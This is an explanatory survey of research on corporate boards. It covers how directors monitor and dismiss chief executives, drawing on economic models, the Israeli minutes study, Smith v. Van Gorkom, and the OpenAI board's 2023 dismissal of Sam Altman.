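Directors can also investigate for themselves, though a friendly board has less reason to. Baldenius, Meng and Qiu (2016), in *Biased Boards*, modelled a chief executive who wants to invest more than is good for shareholders. Before deciding how much to invest, the directors can investigate, and if that fails, they can ask him. A friendly board shares some of his preference for expansion, while an antagonistic board prefers to invest less than shareholders would like.

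A board can learn from its chief executive only if the two want similar things. Suppose that the right investment is either 0 or 1, with equal odds, and that the chief executive has a private signal that is correct 70% of the time. He will report it honestly as long as his bias and the board's differ by no more than 0.2. If he wants to invest 0.25 too much, an unbiased board learns nothing from him, because he would always recommend the larger investment. A board that wants to invest 0.05 too much can get an honest report. Its bias lowers shareholders' average payoff by 0.00125, but the information raises it by 0.02, sixteen times as much. Shareholders should therefore accept the bias if the directors have no other source of information.

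The answer can change if the directors are able to investigate. They investigate harder when they have more to lose from ignorance, as they do when they cannot rely on the chief executive. A friendly board suits a chief executive who is well informed. But if his signal is correct only 55% of the time, his honest report is worth just 0.00125. For some levels of his bias, shareholders then do better to appoint an antagonistic board, one so wary of investment that he will not report honestly to it and the directors have to investigate for themselves.

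Baldenius and his co-authors found an exception for boards that can bind themselves in advance, for example by fixing the amounts they would approve after each possible report. Such rules can lead the chief executive to report honestly even when he and the board want rather different things. Shareholders then no longer need a friendly board to get information from him, and when his bias is intermediate they should choose an antagonistic one, even if he is well informed.

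*Biased Boards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) suggests that directors who represent lenders, or who are former regulators or academics with reputations to protect, tend to be antagonistic, while close social ties to the chief executive make a board friendly. Its extreme example of antagonism is the board of the AI company OpenAI, which removed its chief executive, a decision that was quickly reversed.

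They also pointed to evidence that long-serving chief executives, who presumably know more, tend to have friendlier boards. This fits their theory but is weak support, because a chief executive who had gradually filled the board with allies would produce the same pattern. The link between friendly boards and generous share awards is weak support too. In the published version of the model, Baldenius, Meng and Qiu's *Biased boards* (2019), shareholders use both to get the chief executive to share what he knows. But the same link would appear if friendly directors were overpaying him, which is the usual explanation.

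Hearing from executives and investigating independently are also harder to separate than these models assume. Gregor and Michaeli (2024) note that executives may guide the investigation itself, for instance by selecting the team that examines an acquisition target. A board that commissions such a study may still depend on the executives it is trying to check.

### When the chief executive can ask an AI

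In all of these models, the chief executive has something to gain from talking to the board. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) studies what happens when she can get advice from an AI system instead, privately and at almost no cost.

In Ferreira and Li's model, a chief executive finds a possible deal and tries to assess it. Half the time the problem is too hard for her, and she discovers this when she checks her work. She can then ask the board for help, but asking reveals that she failed. A tough board will then replace her, because a new chief executive would on average be better, while a weak board never will. Shareholders choose the probability that the board is tough, which Ferreira and Li call the board's monitoring intensity.

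In the paper's illustrative figures, the board can solve the problem 60% of the time, success earns the chief executive a bonus of 0.04, and keeping her job is worth 0.048 to her. Asking the board for help therefore brings her an expected bonus of 0.024. If the board is tough with probability *π*, asking also brings an expected loss of 0.048*π*. She will ask only if *π* is at most 0.5, so shareholders choose a board that is tough half the time. They accept that some weak chief executives will stay, because otherwise they would not hear about the failures.

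Now suppose an AI system can solve 20% of the problems the manager cannot. Consulting it reveals nothing to the board, so she gives up less by keeping quiet. To keep her asking the board for help, shareholders must make it friendlier. Her job is then safer, so they can cut her bonus to 0.033, but the smaller bonus also gives her less reason to ask. Monitoring intensity settles at about 0.28, and the chance that the board replaces her falls from 25% to 14%. The company is worth less, and she is no better off, because the lower pay exactly offsets the greater security.

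In this outcome she still takes her failures to the board, because shareholders have adjusted its toughness to ensure that she does. The AI's availability causes the loss, whether or not she uses it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that more than two-thirds of top executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Such light use does not rule out the effect, although an executive would have to regard the AI as a serious alternative to the board's advice.

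AI can also make the chief executive better at solving problems herself. She then needs a smaller bonus to put in effort, so monitoring falls further, to about 0.23 in one of Ferreira and Li's examples. The company still gains in that example because the improvement in her work outweighs the weaker oversight. Whether AI helps shareholders overall depends on which effect is larger.

Giving the board AI as well restores only part of the lost monitoring. If it raised the board's success rate from 60% to 70%, monitoring intensity would recover from 0.28 to about 0.35, still well below the original 0.5. Monitoring would fall even if AI helped both sides equally. Starting from no AI, if the board's success rate rose by ten percentage points and AI could solve 10% of the problems that defeat the chief executive, monitoring would fall from 0.5 to about 0.45. For monitoring to rise, AI would have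 to improve the board's advice considerably more than it improves the chief executive's alternative to that advice. Ferreira called this unlikely in ECGI's *AI in the Boardroom*, because chief executives work with AI every day and most independent directors are part-time.

In Ferreira and Li's model, AI that helps directors discover problems for themselves makes no difference. Shareholders have already made the board friendly enough for the chief executive to report her failures, so directors learn nothing extra by inspecting. This result would change if the board could prove that she had withheld information and cut her pay for it. Ferreira and Li rule this out on the grounds that nobody can describe such complex problems in a contract beforehand.

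They also assume a limit on severance pay. Without one, a company could promise a dismissed chief executive enough money that she would admit failure even to a fully tough board, and this would often be the best arrangement. The limit is realistic, since US tax law heavily penalises payments above about three times base salary, and proxy advisers, which recommend how investors should vote, object to generous exit deals. But part of the problem therefore comes from rules on pay, which legislators and investors could change.

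The assumption most likely to fail is that the board still gives better advice than the AI. If the AI gives better advice, the chief executive has no reason to take a hard problem to the directors, however friendly they are.

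## What do directors do in the boardroom?

Economists' models of boards differ widely on what directors do in meetings. In some, directors choose the company's projects, while in others they only assess the chief executive and decide whether to keep them. Board meetings are private, so researchers mostly infer what directors do from public facts, such as how many of them are independent. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, instead read a year of complete minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, at which directors made a decision or heard an update 2,459 times.

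### Eleven sets of minutes

In the working paper, 67% of the issues that boards discussed were supervisory, such as audits, financial reports and contracts. About 60% of all issues were updates that required no decision, and only 1% concerned strategy. When boards had to decide, management gave them a single option 99% of the time.

The 67% figure depends on a debatable classification. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach counted formalities such as approving the last meeting's minutes as supervisory. They counted the budget and the hiring and firing of executives as managerial, though many people would call these the core of supervision.

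The two versions of the study give different figures for how often boards disagreed with the chief executive. The working paper's abstract gives 3.3%, but in the body of the paper that is how often directors failed to vote unanimously, and boards voted wholly or partly against the chief executive only 2.5% of the time. The abstract of the journal version, *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013), gives 2.5%. Both versions cover eleven companies, so the 3.3% in the working paper's abstract looks like an error rather than a difference in samples.

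Both versions also report that in 63% of meetings, the board asked for more information, took an initiative or did not vote as the chief executive wished. But a meeting covered about six items, and in the working paper boards did one of these things on only 19% of items. More than half of the initiatives were small changes to management's proposal. In one of the larger initiatives, a board spent two meetings discussing which employees should get a company car and then wrote a new policy.

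Directors were most active on audits, contracts and personnel. They rejected at least part of management's proposal on 4.5% of personnel matters but on only 1% of business matters. A likely reason is that an outsider can judge a pay policy without knowing the industry. When one company lost a major strategic partner, its chief executive chose a new one and told the board afterwards. The directors' only vote was on the legal papers, two meetings later.

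Some directors asked to see alternatives, but they usually wanted to know which one management preferred. In one case, the people preparing a company's accounts disagreed about assumptions that would greatly change the results. They asked the board to choose between two sets of assumptions. The directors told them to agree among themselves, and chose only after the dispute had lasted for months.

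These companies are unusual because the state owned nine of the eleven outright. Ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting and did not need good results to keep their seats. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expected directors with more money at stake to be more active. The minutes also leave out anything that directors and executives settled in private.

### What directors say about their work

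Interviews with directors of large American companies give a similar picture. Myles Mace concluded in *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971, cited in Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach) that boards did not usually ask discerning questions. Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver found in *Pawns or Potentates* (1989) that directors behaved more like pawns, and that chief executives usually held the real power. A quarter of a century later, Lorsch thought that boards had improved significantly.

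Lorsch and MacIver reported that directors influenced companies mainly in a crisis. *The Contribution, Power and Influence of Part-time Board Members*, a British study, disputed this, finding that part-time directors also influenced companies in normal times, and not always in ways executives wanted. Part-time chairmen relied mostly on the authority of their position, while other part-time directors relied mostly on persuasion, which seldom shows up in a vote.

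Adams (2009), in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, surveyed all resident directors and chief executives of listed Swedish companies in 2005, and 628 of the 1,796 replied. On average, directors agreed that management gave them enough information. They were more likely to say that they advised the chief executive than that they evaluated management. Those who often gave advice felt better informed and more active in discussions, and those who saw themselves mainly as monitors felt they participated less.

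This fits Adams and Ferreira's theory that chief executives share more information with a board that can advise them. But Adams measured perceptions, and a director who has not heard about a problem may believe that management reports everything. Causation could also run in the other direction, if chief executives seek advice from directors who already know a lot.

### Votes against management in China

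Since 2004, China has required listed companies to disclose how their independent directors vote. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao collected all 859 proposals up to 2012 on which at least one independent director abstained or voted against. They estimate that this happened in about 0.6% of board meetings. With an average of 3.6 proposals a meeting, that is roughly one proposal in 400, whereas the Israeli directors split on about one decision in 30. In more than two-thirds of the Chinese cases, only one director dissented.

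Dissent rarely stopped a proposal, but outsiders took it as a sign that something might be wrong. The company's shares fell by an average of 2.6% around the announcement, press coverage rose to more than four times its normal level, banks became less willing to lend, and regulators took more enforcement action. A director who loses the vote can therefore still create problems for the people behind a dubious plan.

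Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies can't explain their results. Younger directors and those with better reputations dissented more. Directors in their first three-year term, who might need management's support for a second, dissented less than colleagues in their final term. Dissenters later gained more seats on other boards, which is consistent with Fama and Jensen's argument about reputation. However, *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* found no long-run reward for vigilant directors in China, perhaps because controlling shareholders often decide who joins a board and prefer lax monitors.

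### Hours and pages

American directors give their boards more time than they used to. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) reports that independent directors' annual commitment rose from under 250 hours to more than 300 over a decade. Estimates vary. Spencer Stuart's *Director Pulse Survey* put the average for public companies at 321 hours, based on only 95 directors of public and private companies, while the *Director Pulse Survey* (2024) put it at 242. Three hundred hours is only about six weeks' work for an executive who works 50 hours a week.

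The average set of papers for a board meeting has also grown, reaching 220 pages in 2025, 27% more than in 2019, according to *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026), a guide for British and Irish companies and other organisations. Directors still spend about four hours reading each set. *The state of board effectiveness in 2025* (Board Intelligence, 2025) estimates that they can read up to 30 pages an hour, so in four hours they can read at most 120 pages, a little over half the set. In Pantelides's data, 63% of respondents were not confident that directors had fully read and digested the papers.

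Board Intelligence, which also helped to produce the guide, advises companies on board papers and so has an interest in finding them too long. But Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (2026) reports that half of the organisations in another survey had heard directors complain in the past two years that the materials were too long. Longer papers may not reduce directors' dependence on executives, because executives and their staff write most of them. In Pantelides's data, 54% of respondents said the key messages in their papers were hard to find.

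### Is effective monitoring possible?

In *Are boards designed to fail?*, Boivie, Bednar and colleagues (2016) argued that it is implausible to expect boards to monitor management effectively. Earlier critics had mostly asked whether directors had the right incentives and abilities. Boivie and colleagues asked how much information a group of directors can obtain, process and share with each other. The answer depends on the directors, the board and the company. For example, a director with a full-time job elsewhere has little attention to spare, a board that meets rarely has little time to pool what its members know, and directors of a sprawling company have more to learn.

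They identified ten barriers to monitoring from almost 300 studies and based their argument on these, according to FM magazine's *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight*. In Esade's *Are boards of directors incompetent?*, co-author Ruth Aguilera blames the way companies set up their boards and says directors are not naturally lazy, wicked or incompetent. If she is right, replacing directors with more diligent people would help less than reformers hope.

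Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015) had taken a more hopeful view a year earlier. They focused on individual directors, who in their account need independence, expertise in the matter at hand, enough time and the motivation to use it in order to monitor well. A board may need only one such director for each major subject, provided the others listen. This answers part of the argument about overload, because not every director has to understand everything.

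Some evidence suggests that a few directors matter much more than the rest. Fogel and Ma studied independent directors who died suddenly, because the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the company's performance. Share prices fell significantly when the director had been powerful, meaning well placed in the network of business contacts, but not when other independent directors died. Fogel and Ma also linked powerful directors to fewer value-destroying acquisitions, and suggested that such directors have better information, more credibility when they challenge executives, or both. Liu similarly found that Chinese directors who were more central in the network of shared board seats dissented more.

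These results count against the claim that no board can monitor well. They also support Boivie and colleagues' diagnosis, because the directors who made a difference probably had sources of information outside the company, and investors seem to have thought the others were easy to replace. But some of the powerful directors' value may have come from useful introductions rather than monitoring.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

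The Israeli boards' 97.5% approval rate does not prove that they are rubber stamps, because it leaves out plans that executives dropped before proposing them. Jiang and colleagues point out that managers are less likely to bring a dubious proposal to directors they expect to resist it.

Suppose executives consider 100 plans in a year, of which 80 would benefit shareholders and 20 would benefit only the executives. A lax board rejects two of the bad plans, while a strict board would reject all 20 if it saw them. But if the executives know how strict their board is, they might drop 18 of the bad plans in advance and propose only two, wrongly expecting approval, so the strict board would also reject only two.

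| Board | Plans proposed | Plans rejected | Approval rate | Bad plans carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 100 | 2 | 98% | 18 |
| Strict, and executives know it | 82 | 2 | 98% | 0 |
| Strict, but executives do not know it | 100 | 20 | 80% | 0 |

The first two boards have the same approval rate, to the nearest percentage point, but one changes nearly a fifth of what executives would otherwise do and the other changes almost nothing. A low approval rate may only mean that executives are bad at predicting what their board will approve.

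Vote records also omit much of what happens in the meeting. At two of the Israeli companies, the board thought the chief executive's budget needed deep cuts. One board made its chief executive write a new budget. At the other company, the chief executive said he regarded such interference as close to a vote of no confidence. The directors then approved the budget he wanted, and their vote appears in the data as agreement.

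At two others, management asked for approval of expensive early-retirement plans. One board approved almost immediately, after the chief executive gave a total cost without explaining what it included. The other received detailed costs, asked which employees would qualify and which professions their replacements would come from, and approved only at the next meeting, once it had the answers. Both decisions count the same in the approval rate, which also leaves out pressure that boards apply outside the vote. Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive that year or were in the process of doing so, and in at least two cases the board had forced a departure that looked voluntary from outside.

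To tell steering from rubber-stamping, researchers would need to know what executives wanted to do before they considered the board's reaction. Early drafts of proposals would help, as would internal messages in which managers drop or shrink a plan because they expect directors to object. Researchers could also study changes to the board that are unrelated to the company's plans, such as a director's sudden death or a new law on directors' duties. If executives then bring different proposals, the board was probably influencing them, even if the approval rate stays the same. If the proposals do not change, either the directors had little influence or the executives already wanted what the directors wanted.

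Resignations can add to this evidence. After China recently raised the penalties for directors who fail to detect false accounts, more directors resigned, especially from companies where misreporting was more likely, according to Yang's *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice*. Yang also reports that objections to financial proposals often came before a resignation. Those directors evidently knew or suspected more than their earlier approvals suggested.

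How directors respond to a badly prepared proposal is also revealing. Outsiders rarely find out, but a lawsuit can put the details on record.

### Smith v. Van Gorkom

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) is the classic case of uninformed approval. Jerome Van Gorkom was chairman and chief executive of Trans Union, which mainly leased railway cars. In September 1980, as he neared retirement, he privately suggested to the investor Jay Pritzker that Pritzker buy the company for $55 a share, when the shares traded at about $38. Van Gorkom had calculated whether a buyer could finance that price largely with debt, but not what Trans Union was worth.

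Pritzker agreed to the price and demanded an answer within three days. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on Saturday, 20 September, without telling most of the directors what it was about. At a meeting of senior managers an hour earlier, nearly everyone had opposed the sale, and the finance chief, Donald Romans, had called the price too low. Van Gorkom then gave the board a twenty-minute talk. The directors had no documents, and neither they nor Van Gorkom had read the merger agreement. They approved it after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed it that evening, without having read it, at a party for the opening of the Chicago opera season.

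Four of the five outside directors ran companies, and the fifth had been dean of the University of Chicago's business school. The court accepted that the board knew Trans Union's business and finances well. But nobody asked Van Gorkom how he had arrived at $55. Romans told the board that the price was at the beginning of the fair range, and nobody asked him why or asked to see his study. The court thought that, if asked, Romans would have explained that the study did not value the company and that senior managers considered the offer inadequate. Directors could have asked these questions without knowing how to value a company.

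The court found the directors grossly negligent, so the business judgment rule did not protect them. Delaware law lets directors rely on officers' reports, but the court said this meant "good faith, not blind, reliance", and a talk about an agreement the speaker had not read did not qualify as a report. Holders of 69.9% of the shares had later voted for the merger, but the vote did not protect the directors because they had not told shareholders all the material facts.

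The directors may still have got a good price. It was well above the market price, and a search for other buyers that autumn and winter produced no completed rival bid. The lower court had ruled in the directors' favour partly on these grounds. But the search was a poor test of the price, because General Electric's credit arm, the only serious bidder it attracted, refused to make an offer unless Trans Union first cancelled its agreement with Pritzker. The Supreme Court judged how the directors had made their decision, and considered only what they could have known that Saturday.

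According to Open Casebook, *Smith v. Van Gorkom (Del. 1985)* is the only case in which Delaware's courts have made directors without a conflict of interest pay damages for a lack of care. The price of directors' liability insurance soared, and Delaware's legislature responded by permitting the charter exemptions from such damages that are now standard. In Open Casebook's view, a Delaware court probably wouldn't hold directors liable on the same facts today, even without an exemption.

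## Do boards dismiss chief executives who perform badly?

Deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive takes less knowledge of the business than judging a strategy, because directors can go by results. Directors who cannot tell whether a merger is a good idea may still notice that the company keeps losing money. But they have to work out how much of a bad result was the chief executive's fault and whether a successor would do better.

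Poor results make dismissal more likely, but not by much. *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) reports that in earlier studies, the yearly chance of a forced departure was only 2 to 6 percentage points higher at the worst-performing tenth of companies than at the best-performing tenth.

*Outside directors and CEO turnover* (Weisbach, 1988) found that chief executives' departures were more strongly associated with poor results where outside directors dominated the board than where the company's own executives did. This held for both share returns and accounting profits. The most likely explanation is that executives on the board depend on the chief executive for their careers, but they may also act on information that researchers cannot see. The finding does not prove that adding outsiders makes a board stricter, because directors who already want to stand up to the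 chief executive may be the ones who recruit outsiders.

### Bad managers and bad luck

Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), in *Assessing Managerial Ability*, set out the standard model of how a board should interpret a chief executive's record. Each chief executive has a fixed ability that nobody can observe, and each year's result is ability plus luck. If zero stands for the ability of the average candidate, the board's best estimate after *t* years is

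*t* × *s* / (*t* + *k*)

where *s* is the average result so far, and *k* is the variance of luck divided by the variance of ability. The board should dismiss the chief executive if the estimate is so far below zero that an average successor would be worth the cost of the change.

Suppose that ability varies between chief executives with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points of annual return, and luck varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 4 points, so *k* is 4. Suppose also that replacing a chief executive costs the equivalent of 2 points a year.

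| Years of results | Share of the shortfall to blame on the chief executive | Average yearly shortfall that justifies dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10 points |
| 2 | 33% | 6 points |
| 4 | 50% | 4 points |
| 8 | 67% | 3 points |

A board should therefore keep most chief executives who have a bad first year. About 8% of chief executives would have a four-year record bad enough to justify dismissal. Even a chief executive exactly at that threshold has a one-in-thirteen chance of being better than the average candidate.

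If directors liked their chief executives and found dismissal so unpleasant that they treated it as twice as expensive, they would dismiss only about 0.2% of them after four years. But if luck varied by 8 points instead of 4, even directors who cared only about shareholders would dismiss just 1.3%. A low dismissal rate can therefore mean either that directors are too loyal or that results are hard to interpret.

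Chief executives also know that the board judges them by results. Hermalin and Weisbach describe models in which executives respond by neglecting long-term investments to raise current profits, or by choosing the riskiest project available because its outcome reveals least about their ability. Studies they review suggest that managers do favour quick returns, especially when their pay depends on the share price.

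### Blame for an industry's troubles

A board can remove some of the luck from its judgement of a chief executive by comparing the company with its rivals, as Holmström's informativeness principle recommends. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, tested whether boards do this, using 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009. A fall in industry performance from the 90th percentile to the 10th doubled the chance of a forced departure, but would have had no effect if boards had fully allowed for industry conditions. Boards partly allowed for the industry's performance, and allowed more for the stock market's, but not enough. Jenter and Kanaan noted that earlier studies had found boards did filter out such shocks in the 1970s and 1980s.

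In a 2010 version of the paper, they concluded that boards systematically misjudge who deserves credit or blame. Fisman et al. (2014), in *Governance and CEO Turnover*, suggest such errors may arise when shareholders heavily influence the decision to dismiss. If so, giving more power to shareholders, the less expert principal, could make dismissals less accurate.

Boards may be right to dismiss more chief executives in a slump, even though none of them caused it. A slump may require different skills, or expose weak managers whose failings were invisible during a boom.

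### Disguised dismissals

Companies do not have to reveal why a chief executive left, so researchers have to guess which departures were forced. Most use a rule devised by Robert Parrino in 1997, which counts a departure as forced if the *Wall Street Journal* in effect reports a firing, and also counts most sudden or unexplained departures of people under 60. The rule therefore classifies nearly everyone who leaves after 60 as retiring voluntarily, although some were forced out.

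Jenter and Lewellen avoided the guesswork by estimating how many departures would not have happened if performance had been good. They assumed that departures from the best-performing companies have nothing to do with poor results, and attributed any higher rate at other companies to performance. If 7% of chief executives leave each year when results are excellent and 20% leave when they are terrible, the rate of departures caused by bad performance is (0.20 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.07), or 14%. Dividing by 1 − 0.07 excludes chief executives who would have left anyway.

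By this method, bad performance caused 38% to 55% of all departures, about twice the share that earlier studies had classified as forced. Even supposedly voluntary departures were twice as common at the worst-performing companies (13.7% a year) as at the best (6.8%).

The method also weakens the case that long-serving chief executives become safe from dismissal. Under Parrino's rule, the rate of forced departures falls from 4.6% in the second year of tenure to 1.0% from the seventeenth year on. The rate of departures caused by performance falls only from 7.0% to 5.3% over the same period.

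However, the board had no part in some of these departures. A chief executive may retire early because a failing company is miserable to run, or delay retirement because a successful one is enjoyable. Jenter and Lewellen's figures therefore probably overstate how often boards remove chief executives, while Parrino's rule understates it.

They also found that boards respond to the last three or four years of results and ignore older ones, and that a bad year counts about as much in a chief executive's tenth year as in the early years. In the standard model, every year should count equally, and each new one should matter less as the record grows. Boards may favor recent results because a chief executive's ability, or fit with the company, changes over time, which would make those results the best guide.

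### The cost of firing

Large American companies dismiss about 2% of their chief executives each year. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, Taylor (2010) used a model in which boards gradually learn about a chief executive's ability to estimate how much a dismissal would have to cost to explain that rate. He found that boards behave as if replacing the chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million. In an interview for The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011), he put the figure at about $1.3 billion.

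Boards are right to fire so few chief executives if shareholders bear all of that cost, but Taylor estimated that shareholders bear only $300 million of it, through severance pay, recruitment fees and the upheaval under a new management team. He attributed the other $1 billion to entrenchment, meaning burdens that fall on directors but not shareholders, such as the stress of the decision or the loss of a business ally. His model predicts that without entrenchment, boards would fire 13% of chief executives a year and shareholder value would rise by 3%.

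Taylor's estimate of entrenchment is what remains after his model has accounted for everything else, so it depends on the model's assumptions. If the press misses many disguised dismissals, the true dismissal rate is above 2%, and boards are less reluctant than they appear. They are also less reluctant than they appear if results are noisier than he assumed. *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching* (Nickerson, 2013) gives more weight to real costs. It estimates that replacing a chief executive costs the median company 20% of its annual earnings. In Nickerson's model, this cost lowers the company's value by 4.8%, mainly because it leads companies to keep chief executives who would suit another firm better.

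Taylor found less entrenchment after 1990 than before, and almost none in the larger half of the S&P 500, perhaps because directors of those companies care more about their public reputations. He added that shareholders may sensibly accept some entrenchment, because a friendly board helps to attract talented people who fear dismissal. That fear is reasonable, since fired chief executives who find another chief executive job typically run a company 90% smaller.

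In Taylor's model, removing all entrenchment would raise the profitability of S&P 500 companies by only 0.5%. Boards already fire the worst chief executives. The others can do a good deal of damage before the board is sure about them, because a board that relies on results cannot act until the harm appears in those results.

### Turnover in 2025 and 2026

Chief executives have recently been leaving more often. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) counted 168 new chief executives in 2025 at the 1,500 American companies in the index, the most since 2010. Nearly 40% of those who left had served less than five years. *Global CEO Turnover Index* (O'Kelley, Sanderson and Combe, 2026) counted 234 departures across 13 stock indices worldwide, an eight-year high, including 59 from the S&P 500. In the first quarter of 2026, 22 S&P 500 chief executives left, one more than a year earlier,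 but their average tenure rose from 8.3 years to 11.8.

These figures include ordinary retirements, so they do not show that boards have become stricter about performance. The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* attributes many of the 2025 departures to new strategies and long-term succession planning. Fortune (2026) mentions a backlog of departures from the pandemic, when boards preferred continuity. It also reports an argument that boards now include fewer current or former chief executives and so have less sympathy for the person in the job.

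Boards can more easily dismiss a chief executive for misconduct than for poor performance, because directors can judge conduct without understanding the business. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 17 departures over alleged professional misconduct in the first nine months of 2026, against 5 in all of 2025, according to Ewen (2026), *CEO exits due to misconduct have doubled compared to 2024*. In November 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, four days after the board announced an investigation into his relationship with a technology executive, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*. Nvidia was one of the world's most valuable companies, and Huang did not resign because of its results.

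### The dismissal of Sam Altman

A board can have a clear legal right to dismiss its chief executive and still be unable to make the dismissal last. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could raise money from investors and pay them a limited return. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and its duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat and could not remove directors.

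On Friday, 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The four were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two directors were Altman and the president, Greg Brockman, who lost his post as chairman and then resigned from the company. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

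OpenAI was thriving, and the directors' complaint was about what Altman told them. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. Sutskever testified in a 2025 deposition that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of repeated lying. Much of its material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The outside directors thus relied heavily on two of Altman's subordinates when judging him.

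The board made Murati interim chief executive, but she supported Altman's return. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

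Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

The directors had formal authority over Altman's job, but the real authority belonged to people who could take most of OpenAI's value elsewhere. That value depended on the staff's knowledge and on Microsoft's money and computers. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and was ready to hire the staff. Employees also had money at stake, because Altman's removal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, the option to replace a chief executive is worth nothing if replacement is infinitely expensive, and the employees'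 threat to leave came close to making it so.

The directors had also done little to win support. They had no permanent successor ready and had not consulted Microsoft. Because they did not publish their evidence, employees had to decide whether to believe a vague accusation against a leader they knew.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. After conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing more than 30,000 documents, the lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and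 had not expected the firing to destabilise the company. Altman then rejoined the board.

Outsiders cannot check these conclusions because the full report stayed private, and the board that commissioned it was formed in the deal that brought Altman back. The criticism of the process is reasonable, though a longer inquiry would also have given Altman more time to organise his supporters.

### Formal powers at OpenAI and Anthropic

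In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time, and those directors can dismiss the chief executive. The nonprofit therefore formally kept the power it had used in 2023, but when the change took effect, the two boards had mostly the same members, including Altman. Employees could also threaten to leave again under the new structure.

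Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation. It applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale, according to Lichtenberg (2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A single special share would give the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Popular AI (2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Means would have called this control through a legal device. The co-founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, so a group that includes top management could outvote all the other shareholders on these matters.

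A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of Anthropic's directors, who could in principle dismiss the chief executive. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and it will run the company only once enough founders have left. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees might be able to protect their chief executive with a vote, provided the founders agreed, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to get theirs back.

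## How do executives gain influence over their own boards?

Sam Altman needed his employees' help because most of OpenAI's directors had turned against him. Few chief executives get into that position. Many have a say in who joins the board, know the directors socially, or have learned how to keep them friendly. Board capture is executives' influence over the choice, loyalty or views of the directors who are meant to check them. Shareholders can't rely on a captured board to use its legal powers, even though it keeps all of them.

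### Choosing the directors

Shareholders nearly always elect the people the company nominates, so whoever controls the nominations largely controls the board. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models how a board that the chief executive helps to choose can still be an effective check on him. In the model, the existing directors bargain with him, openly or tacitly, over who will fill vacancies. His bargaining power depends on how much better the directors think he is than any likely successor, and they revise that estimate as results come in. He can get friendlier directors after good results, because the board does not want to lose him, but after bad results the board becomes more independent or replaces him.

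A board that thinks well of its chief executive may give up little by agreeing to add directors who will monitor him less. Suppose that directors who monitor hard can discover his true ability, that replacing him costs nothing, and that their current estimate of his ability has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points of annual return. If they think he is average, finding out is worth 0.8 points a year, because there is an even chance that they should replace him. If they think he is 2 points better than average, it is worth less than 0.2 points. But directors who join in good years may still be on the board when results turn bad.

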